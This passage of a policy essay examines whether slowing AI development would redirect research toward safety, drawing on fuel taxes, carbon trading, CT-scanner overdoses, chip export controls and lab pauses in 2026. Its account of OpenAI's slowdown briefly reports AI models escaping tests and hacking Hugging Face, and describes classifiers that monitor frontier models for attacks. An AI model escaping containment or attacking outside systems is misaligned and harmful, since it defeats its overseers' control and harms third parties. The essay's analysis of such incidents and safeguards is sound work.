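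All three estimates of σ are above one, so none of these fields shows the reversal that the model predicts for complements. These results offer limited reassurance about AI, because Acemoglu chose technologies that largely compete for the same task, and much safety work does not compete with capability work in that way.

The estimates also bear on whether the effect of a temporary push lasts. In the model, research can tip permanently from one technology to the other only if δ exceeds 1/σ. That threshold is 0.37 for cars and 0.59 for automation, and the estimates of δ are well below both. If a government raised fuel prices for five years and then cut them, car research should therefore drift back toward its old mix. Aghion and colleagues do suggest that governments could relax a strong policy once clean knowledge had accumulated, but their simulation keeps the price high throughout, so it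 does not test this. Their estimates come from years in which fuel prices fell as well as rose, and they assume research responds to both in the same way, which implies that cheaper fuel would move research back.

Acemoglu presents the numbers as suggestive. Some changes to the sample or the statistical method raise δ for automation, and the ten-year estimates for cars show a weaker response to fuel prices than the five-year ones.

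### A carbon price and an electric car quota

The European Union's Emissions Trading System requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, which puts a price on emissions. The system covers only installations that meet certain criteria, such as size, so economists can compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones.

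Using this method, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* that the system raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10 percent. The companies' other patenting did not fall, so by the first test, low-carbon research seems to have grown without drawing effort away from other research.

Across Europe, the system increased low-carbon patenting by only about 1 percent, because unregulated companies did not patent more and the regulated companies had evidently produced only about a tenth of all low-carbon patents. A rule that binds the heaviest users of a technology can miss most of the people who might invent a better one. A price or limit on frontier AI labs might likewise do little for safety researchers at universities or in small companies, unless the labs paid them for their work.

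China's credit rule for car makers had a different side effect. Makers need credits for low fuel consumption and for producing electric and other new-energy vehicles, and they can use electric cars to offset petrol cars that burn too much fuel. Zhang (2025) found that innovation shifted toward electric vehicles and intelligent car technology, and that path dependence weakened. But the fuel economy of petrol cars improved more slowly, because makers could comply by building electric cars instead. If a rule for AI let labs earn credit for research on safer designs, they might do less to make the models already in use safe. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how long those models stay in use.

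### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

In October 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. CT scanners combine X-rays from many angles into detailed images. The hospital had changed a scanner's settings to see blood flow better. Reporters soon found other cases, and the New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. A bill to require certification for operators of such machines never passed, and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules. The main change was in how dangerous doctors and patients thought the machines were.

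Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used the episode to test whether fear of a product leads companies to make it safer. They compared the eight patent categories for X-ray and CT equipment that concern radiation protection or dose control with the other 132 categories for the same equipment. After 2010, each safety category received about 1.8 more patents a year than expected from the earlier pattern, an increase of about 110 percent.

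Patenting in the other categories stayed about level, which suggests that companies didn't just move engineers from those categories to the safety ones. Such a shift would have made this comparison exaggerate the increase. Safety patents also rose relative to more distant technologies, such as replacement joints and pacemakers, by 56 to 87 percent in most versions of the comparison and by 36 percent in the strictest. The total therefore seems to have grown a little, by about 14 patents a year (1.8 in each of eight categories) in a field that averaged around 415.

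New products changed too. Applications to the FDA for diagnostic devices that use radiation rose by about 30 percent relative to applications for other medical devices, and nearly all of the increase came from applications that mentioned the radiation dose. These applications are better evidence of safety than patents alone, because a company can patent an idea and never use it.

Some of the new features were simple, such as dose displays and alarms for unusually high settings. Another was iterative reconstruction, a method that starts from a guess at the image and improves it step by step, producing good images with much less radiation. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s but had shelved it because computing a single slice took about 45 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers had narrowed the gap by 2010, and manufacturers invested heavily in the method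 after the scandal. It could cut the dose by up to 90 percent, but at first it was still slower and gave worse images for some purposes. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to how the images looked.

This case clearly passes the second test, because there was more safety knowledge at the same level of capability. Hospitals could do much the same scans with less radiation, and they were willing to give up some speed and image quality to do so.

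The money came from customers, as hospitals used high-radiation procedures less but spent more on making them safe. Galasso and Luo found that the number of these procedures for older Americans fell by about 20 percent relative to comparable procedures and had not recovered by 2017. Yet hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The largest manufacturers gained most, including GE, whose scanners were involved in the first accidents.

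### What a rule makes expensive

| | Car makers and fuel | EU carbon market | CT overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became costlier | Fuel, and so emissions | Emissions | Selling machines with high doses |
| Safer or cleaner innovation | Rose by about 10% for a 10% price rise | Rose by up to 10% at regulated companies | Roughly doubled |
| Other innovation | Fell by about 6% | No fall | About level |
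| Total | Fell at first, later about level | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |

In each of these cases, companies faced pressure over the harm itself or something closely tied to it. A fuel tax, for example, is nearly a tax on emissions, because a litre of petrol releases the same carbon whoever burns it. A company could avoid this pressure by finding a less harmful way to do the same job, but that would not help it under a rule aimed at the activity itself.

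Suppose a company can develop one of two products. Product A is worth 100 and does 10 units of harm, while product B is worth 95 and does 2. A charge of 1 per unit of harm leaves A worth 90 and B worth 93, so the company switches to B. A flat charge of 10 leaves A worth 90 and B worth 85, so the company stays with A. A one-year pause on both also leaves A ahead, because it delays them equally.

Slowdown proposals also differ in whether they restrict activity in general or target harm. A general halt or a chip shortage restricts activity, and the example suggests that it would mostly delay research. A cap on capability research is more selective, but it treats dangerous and relatively safe capability projects alike. Safety gates come closer to targeting harm, but they depend on measuring it. Inspectors can read the radiation dose of a scan off a machine and calculate the carbon in a litre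 of fuel, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. If a gate measures the wrong thing, labs will get better at meeting that measure instead of making their models safer.

Compute is easy to count, but as a proxy for danger it is less reliable than fuel is for carbon emissions, which fall by half when a car burns half as much petrol. A lab that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the chips would pay half the charge on compute. The charge would also fall on safety research, because labs use chips for that too.

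Pressure on the wrong companies can also reduce innovation overall. Galasso and Luo describe their 2018 study of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. When the suppliers suddenly faced a much higher risk of lawsuits, they restricted supplies instead of making anything safer, and innovation in implants fell sharply. The suppliers had little to gain from staying in the implant business, and the implant makers, who might have improved the product, lost a material they needed. A chip or cloud company that became liable for everything its customers did with AI could respond the same way.

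### Whether anyone will pay for the safer product

Companies shifted their research because they expected customers to buy the improved products. Car buyers could choose a hybrid, and hospitals could order a scanner with a lower dose. Hospitals had a direct interest in safety because some of the harm fell on people they cared about or who could sue them. Drivers gain little themselves from lower emissions, so the tax had to give them a reason to choose a hybrid.

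Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, point out that even within one industry, safety features differ in how much buyers will pay for them and in how well they protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. AI customers likewise pay to avoid costly accidents but have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, so a slowdown that worked through customers would mostly favour accident prevention.

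The scanner makers also had room to improve safety. In Galasso and Luo's model, greater fear of a product always moves investment toward safer versions, but its effect on total innovation depends on how much safer science can make the product. Total innovation rises if existing products are far less safe than they could be, because the new safety work outweighs the projects that companies drop, and falls if they are already close to the limit. CT scanners in 2009 were far from the limit, and a method for large dose reductions was available but unused. Some AI safety measures are similarly known but expensive or inconvenient. For the harder parts of alignment, nobody has a finished method, and more fear or higher costs would not produce one quickly.

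### From cars and scanners to AI labs

Patents suit these industries unusually well. In a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories that Aghion and colleagues cite, those working on medical equipment and drugs, special-purpose machinery and cars rated patents most effective against imitation. AI safety researchers mostly publish papers, release code or keep their methods inside the company. A count of AI safety patents could therefore rise because a company's lawyers had become more active, or stay flat while safety research doubled. The patents would also be harder to classify than those for electric motors and combustion engines, because much AI research serves both safety and capability. The FDA applications suggest that a better measure for AI would be which safeguards companies put into the models they release and what those safeguards achieve.

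A more serious difference is that none of these shocks forced anyone to stop selling or using the technology. Car makers went on selling petrol cars, and hospitals went on scanning patients. The companies kept their revenue, their engineers and customers who could tell them what they wanted. Under a full pause on AI development, labs would still have existing products to sell, but they could not win customers with a safer new model until the pause ended. The evidence therefore supports higher costs for dangerous AI much more directly than it supports a halt. The main evidence about a halt is the warning from the implant makers.

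The responses also took years, although they came in two waves. GE and Siemens built iterative reconstruction into their scanners in 2010, within about a year of the scandal, because the idea already existed. The rise in safety patents was not statistically clear in any single year until 2013. AI labs can change course faster, so the same timescale does not apply to them, but their responses may come in the same order. In a slowdown of a few months, labs would have time to adopt safeguards they had already developed but been reluctant to pay for. New safety methods would come later, if the pressure lasted.

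How companies respond to pressure depends as much on how long they expect it to last as on how long it does last. Fuel prices follow something close to a random walk, so the best forecast of next year's price is today's. A car maker that saw prices rise had reason to plan for expensive fuel over the whole life of its next engine. The scandal over CT doses had a similar effect, since hospitals buy scanners to use for years and the industry soon wrote dose checks into its standards. A six-month pause with a known end date gives a lab no such reason to plan for lasting change. Afterwards it will sell its models to the same customers and compete with the same rivals, so its most profitable use of the pause may be to prepare for its end.

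## Where AI research goes when chips are scarce

A rule that makes chips scarce gives labs a reason to work on algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A slowdown imposed through chips could therefore redirect research toward efficiency rather than safety, and each efficiency gain would weaken the slowdown a little.

### How quickly efficiency replaces lost chips

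Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given AI capability about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on one capability scale using scores on 38 benchmarks. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each built by one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds on its own, and attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods.

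At that rate, the requirement halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln 6 = 4.6 months, so a lab that lost half its chips would need about that long to reach a level it could otherwise have reached at once. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a level others have already reached, which would shorten the wait to two or three months.

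These figures make the cut's effect look more temporary than it is. The lab would also have become more efficient with all its chips, so if its efficiency grows at the old rate, it stays 4.6 months behind where it would have been indefinitely. It can catch up only if its efficiency grows faster than before. A shortage could just as well slow that growth, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

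Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, halving research compute would cut the pace to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of what it would otherwise be. A sixfold yearly gain, for example, would become a 3.7-fold one. This calculation assumes that the lab's stock of chips would otherwise have stayed constant.

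| Efficiency after the lab loses half its chips | Yearly gain | Delay to a level one year away | Delay to a level two years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at the old rate | 6 times | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Slows for lack of experiments | 3.7 times | 10.7 months | 15.1 months |
| Speeds up as researchers switch to it | 8 times | 2.3 months | 0.7 months |

If experiments slow down, each subsequent level is delayed further. If researchers switch to working on efficiency and raise the yearly gain to eightfold, the lab fully catches up after about 2.4 years.

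### How many chips efficiency research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, openly available models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A quarter needed almost no training because they carry out the same calculation faster. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

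That conclusion may be too strong. Barnett could count only published experiments, and so missed failed attempts and much of the later testing of whether a method still helped in large models. The hardware used for a typical innovation also roughly doubled each year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s.

Some methods help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. The design might save 10 percent in a small run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A lab without the chips for large runs would gain little from the method and might never notice its value.

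*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency gains were in the tens of thousands of times for developers who kept increasing their compute, and far lower for small developers. It concludes that limits on compute may hold back the discovery of efficient methods as well as their use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) similarly assumes that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress.

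Small-scale experiments are consistent with this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, researchers would need 13 months to make up for a halving of compute, instead of 4.6. The comparison with Ho and colleagues is loose, because Patel and Han left out the later stages of training and used fairly easy tests.

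*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that AI methods favour large training runs because labs had the chips for them, and suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that work better in small runs. In its extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more. Researchers who expected compute to stay at 10 would stop working on that kind of algorithm and look for one that could improve small runs.

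The length of a restriction therefore also matters here. A lab that expects its chips back in six months has little reason to abandon methods meant for large runs, so it mostly just runs fewer experiments, as in the second row of the table. A lab that expects the shortage to last has a reason to move toward the third row.

### Frontier models trained with modest compute

Labs with plenty of chips also pursue efficiency. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that compute remains an important basis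 for AI research, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible because the 10²⁶ figure covers a model's training but not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it with so little compute.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. At a sixfold improvement a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could soon train dangerous models. The worry has some merit, but the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's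 strongest ones may have used more compute.

Limiting one stage of training can also push research into another. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to intensify reinforcement learning, with new risks for alignment. This would redirect research, but it could leave models less safe at the same level of capability.

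### Chinese labs under export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These controls are the closest case to a slowdown imposed through chips, but they cover only one country and are meant to hold back a rival.

China was still far behind in compute in late 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, at 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer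 of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

The broadest evidence on whether Chinese research moved toward efficiency comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for work on saving compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently, adapting them by changing only a few parameters, or fitting them onto phones. After the October 2022 export controls, Chinese output on these topics rose relative to American output.

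The comparison counts papers, so it can't distinguish a shift toward efficiency from overall growth in AI research. Suppose China and the United States each publish 100 AI papers a quarter, 10 of them on efficiency. If China doubles its output on every topic and American output stays the same, China will publish 10 more efficiency papers than the United States, but efficiency will still make up 10 percent of its AI papers. Chinese AI publishing did grow sharply relative to American publishing in these years. The controls also came only weeks before ChatGPT, which drew researchers in both countries to large language models and to ways of running them cheaply. Comparing efficiency's share of each country's AI research would be more convincing.

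Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied more software projects related to language models in the weeks around four US policy events. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. They inferred each developer's country from the time of day. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised chipmaking in the United States. The result suggests a turn toward openly available models that developers can run and change themselves, but it gives little evidence of what the leading Chinese labs chose to study.

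Most of the methods in DeepSeek's V3 model came from outside the lab, including from places with no chip shortage, even though DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that became inventive because chips were scarce. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the earlier restrictions. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, DeepSeek developed only 5. Barnett thinks even this share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work.

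Anthropic also made large efficiency gains despite having much better access to chips than DeepSeek, which is further evidence against scarcity being the main cause of DeepSeek's gains. Labs have a reason to become more efficient even when chips are plentiful, because they can use the chips they save to run more experiments or serve more customers. Scarcity strengthens that reason, but the Chinese evidence doesn't show by how much.

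When chips are scarce, some research effort shifts to coping with worse hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Chinese companies adapted by processing more users' requests together and splitting the work of answering them between different machines. It also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

The small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence that Chinese labs are exceptionally efficient. With a fourteenth of the compute and equally good methods, a lab would be about 18 months behind at the sixfold rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at only three to six months until recently. But Chinese labs also used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips abroad and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), rented chips alone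 gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, close to the whole capacity of Colossus 2.

In November 2026, the US government and American labs moved to block all three sources. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months. If it does, much of Chinese labs' earlier success in keeping up came from getting round the controls. If Chinese labs keep pace despite having far less compute, that will strengthen the case that scarcity has made them unusually efficient.

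None of this evidence shows a move toward safety research. Jin and colleagues did not count safety papers, and the export controls did not reward Chinese labs for making models safer.

### Cotton during the American Civil War

An older shortage is a cleaner test of whether scarcity changes what people invent. The American Civil War cut off much of the cotton that British mills bought from the Southern states, so manufacturers had to use lower-quality Indian cotton. British inventors had not caused the war, so the shortage is a good natural experiment. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that it led British inventors to develop new technology to make better use of Indian cotton.

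The price of Indian cotton is further evidence. Indian cotton had become abundant relative to American cotton, which would normally lower its relative price. But that price recovered as the new technology became available, because mills could now do more with Indian cotton. In Acemoglu's theory, this can happen only when two inputs are close enough substitutes.

The mills still aimed to make cotton cloth but used a different material. By analogy, labs that could no longer buy the best chips would still try to build more capable models, but would look for ways to get more from older chips, Huawei chips or small training runs. The analogy also suggests that such inventions could raise demand for the weaker chips, so a rule restricting only the most advanced ones would gradually cover less of the compute that mattered.

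The British cotton case fits a general chip shortage less well, because Britain could still buy Indian cotton. Under a global limit on all AI chips, labs could save compute, but they would have no second supply to switch to.

### Universities without large clusters

University researchers have worked for years with far fewer chips than the leading companies, and some have responded by developing more efficient methods. Barnett's catalogue includes RMSNorm, from Edinburgh, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network within a useful range, and FlashAttention, from Stanford and Buffalo, which speeds up a central calculation in language models. Each team used hardware less powerful than three H100s, and large companies then used both methods. An efficiency gain made where chips are scarce therefore also speeds up labs that have plenty, unless the same restriction covers them.

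*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that academic labs already develop methods for small training runs "to some extent". This remark is about algorithms, not about how many academics moved into interpretability, testing or small models because they lacked compute. Academics could plausibly choose those subjects for that reason, since they can study or test an openly available model without training a large one.

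Even a large difference between the research topics of universities and companies would be hard to interpret. People who want to train the largest models tend to leave for companies, and people who prefer to study how models work may stay. Universities would then do more interpretability research even if no researcher had changed subject for lack of chips.

A lottery for computing grants could show whether researchers choose a topic because compute is scarce or because they prefer it. A funder would give a large allocation to half of its applicants at random. If 40 percent of the losers and 30 percent of the winners later worked on interpretability, scarcity would explain 10 percentage points of the losers' share, and the other 30 would have worked on it even with the grant. The result would apply only to people who had asked for more compute. Myers found that scientists mostly apply for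 funding for work close to what they already do, so the effect could be small, at least in the first few years.

### Which research pays when chips are expensive

A chip shortage favours efficiency research. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on chips, and one project would cut the number it needs by a tenth. The price of chips then doubles, and without the project, the lab would keep using the same number. The table compares this project with two safety projects, in millions of dollars.

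| Project | Value to the lab | Cost of staff | Cost of chips | Net gain before | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 100, then 200 | 40 | 20, then 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Safety, large experiments | 50 | 20 | 20, then 40 | 10 | −10 |
| Safety, few chips | 50 | 38 | 2, then 4 | 10 | 8 |

The value of the efficiency project doubles because each chip it saves is worth twice as much. The value of the safety projects doesn't change, so the lab drops the one that needs large experiments and keeps the one that needs few chips. Safety research shrinks overall and shifts toward methods that need fewer chips. Research on catastrophic risk fares worse if the lab values it at less than the $50 million in the example.

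When chips are scarce, a lab can more easily spare capability researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, halving a lab's compute reduces the contribution of one more capability researcher by 27 percent. The lab would so lose less by moving someone to safety work that needs few chips, such as reading a model's answers for signs of deception. But it could earn more by moving that person to efficiency research, so the shift toward safety would probably need outside pressure.

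Reserving chips for safety research could shift the balance toward safety. Take a lab with 100 chips and Gan's baseline split (50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers). If it loses half its chips and keeps that split, it has 25 for capability research and 2.5 for safety. If a regulator requires it to keep 5 for safety and it divides the other 45 as before, capability research gets about 24. The ratio of safety chips to capability chips is then slightly more than twice as high, and the lab's other work loses only 2.5 chips. Any efficiency gain that also reduced the compute needed for safety experiments would let the lab run more of them on those five chips.

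## What AI companies have done with delays and safety pledges

Gan recalls that in July 2023 OpenAI promised to reserve chips for safety in much this way. Over the next four years, it would spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on superintelligence alignment, the problem of keeping control of AI much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

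The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only compute that OpenAI already had or had ordered. If the company's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be just over 1 percent of its total four years later.

OpenAI apparently never gave the team even that much. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. The team had published some research by then, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

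Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed a safety team's resources as a critical factor in how safe an organisation's systems are. These resources include whether the team exists, how many people it has, and how much compute and money for data it gets. OpenAI's team first fell short on compute and was then disbanded. OpenAI published no account of what the team received, so the evidence is what insiders told a reporter and what Leike wrote when he left. The company was also not slowing down at the time. The case therefore shows how weak a voluntary commitment to set aside compute for safety can be when capability research and products need the same chips. A slowdown would ease that competition only if it limited the compute used for capability research and products.

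### The six-month pause that no lab took

No leading lab announced a pause after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for one of six months, so the episode doesn't show what labs do with a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. When asked about the letter in April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he did not commit the company to a pause, and it went on developing GPT-4.

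The leading labs publicly held back frontier training only after another three years, and each did so alone and for its own reasons.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

Two events led OpenAI to slow some of its work. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's rules, a critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

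OpenAI went further on August 18. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI had also stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Some of that research had resumed under tighter controls by then, but much of the work with Astra had not.

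Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, and product work during the pause. So the slowdown covered the riskiest training rather than capability research in general.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety. The best figure for the size of this shift is the amount of hardware used for monitoring. OpenAI now runs classifiers that check its frontier models' internal activity and tool use for signs of an attack, and a second set that examines whatever the first set flags. This monitoring takes about 20 percent as much hardware as the work it monitors, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. The figure is relative to the monitored work, not to all the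 compute OpenAI uses to run models internally, as Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?*. If the monitored work took a tenth of a lab's compute, monitoring would take another 2 percent.

Monitoring is ongoing work that makes the present models less dangerous to develop, but it adds to safety knowledge only if researchers study what it detects. Other parts of the response were research, such as training models to be more honest about what they have done.

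OpenAI's largest run was waiting for more evidence of alignment, which gave the company a reason to produce that evidence. In that respect the slowdown worked like a safety gate, and of the steps in this record it came closest to making capability research depend on safety research. But OpenAI set the standard and decided whether it had met it. TechSpot notes that the company gave no date for the start of the slowdown or for the return to its normal pace, so outsiders can't say how much time the slowdown gained. OpenAI's motives are also uncertain, because a little over a week earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action if the labs did not slow down.

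### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

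*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that over the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work "for the indefinite future", and that it was now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), the teams that advance frontier capabilities. This is the clearest case in the record of a company moving people from capability research to safety during a slowdown. However, not all of the work is safety research. Making a model's weights harder to steal, for example, does not improve its alignment, and Anthropic did not say how many people went to each kind of work.

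The company took three other steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment.

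*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delays to release and internal use costly. Holding back a release loses revenue but leaves researchers free to continue, whereas limiting internal use can slow them. The 14-day delay to internal use lets alignment researchers use the new model first, as would the longer one Amodei proposes for legislation, but two weeks is a short head start.

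Smaller-scale research continued throughout, and customers kept access to all of Anthropic's existing models. The company did not say what it did with the chips that would have trained the new model. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. The reassignment of 100 staff is evidence against the suspicion, because a lab between training runs would not need to move them. It isn't conclusive, though, since the chips could have been used for capability research while those people did other work.

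Amodei reserved the right to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, so the company would again decide for itself whether it was ready to proceed. For the longer term, he suggested that Congress could give a federal centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. He said he was open to limits on research compute but preferred to block training and deployment until safeguards had caught up, because that gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

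Amodei also expects one company's example to spread. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for inexpensive practices, but delaying a frontier model is expensive, and there is little evidence that one company's delay leads others to do the same. OpenAI had slowed down three months earlier, after its own incident, so it was not following Anthropic. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced anything comparable. Google kept updating Gemini through the year, although Johnson names it among the companies whose models had escaped from internal tests that summer.

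### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

Most of the gap comes from the research that continued. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues centrally estimate, it becomes about 23 percent more efficient in six weeks. If the lab's compute also doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it has about 17 percent more chips by January. A run that starts then has about 44 percent more effective compute than the same run would have had in November. It produces roughly the model Anthropic could have trained in January anyway.

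The lab loses six weeks' use of the model it would have started in November. A simplified calculation, much cruder than Lifland's, gives a sense of the loss. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, getting it 42 days late delays research by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The delay grows with the new model's advantage over the old one. If research stopped altogether without the new model, the delay would be the full six weeks.

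In a footnote, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". He and Lifland may both be right if Amodei meant the delay to the next model, which could arrive weeks late while the more dangerous models after it arrive almost on time.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff period, because it applies to every new frontier model. His median estimates are a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent support. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to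 pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay only if all capability research stopped during each one, but research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

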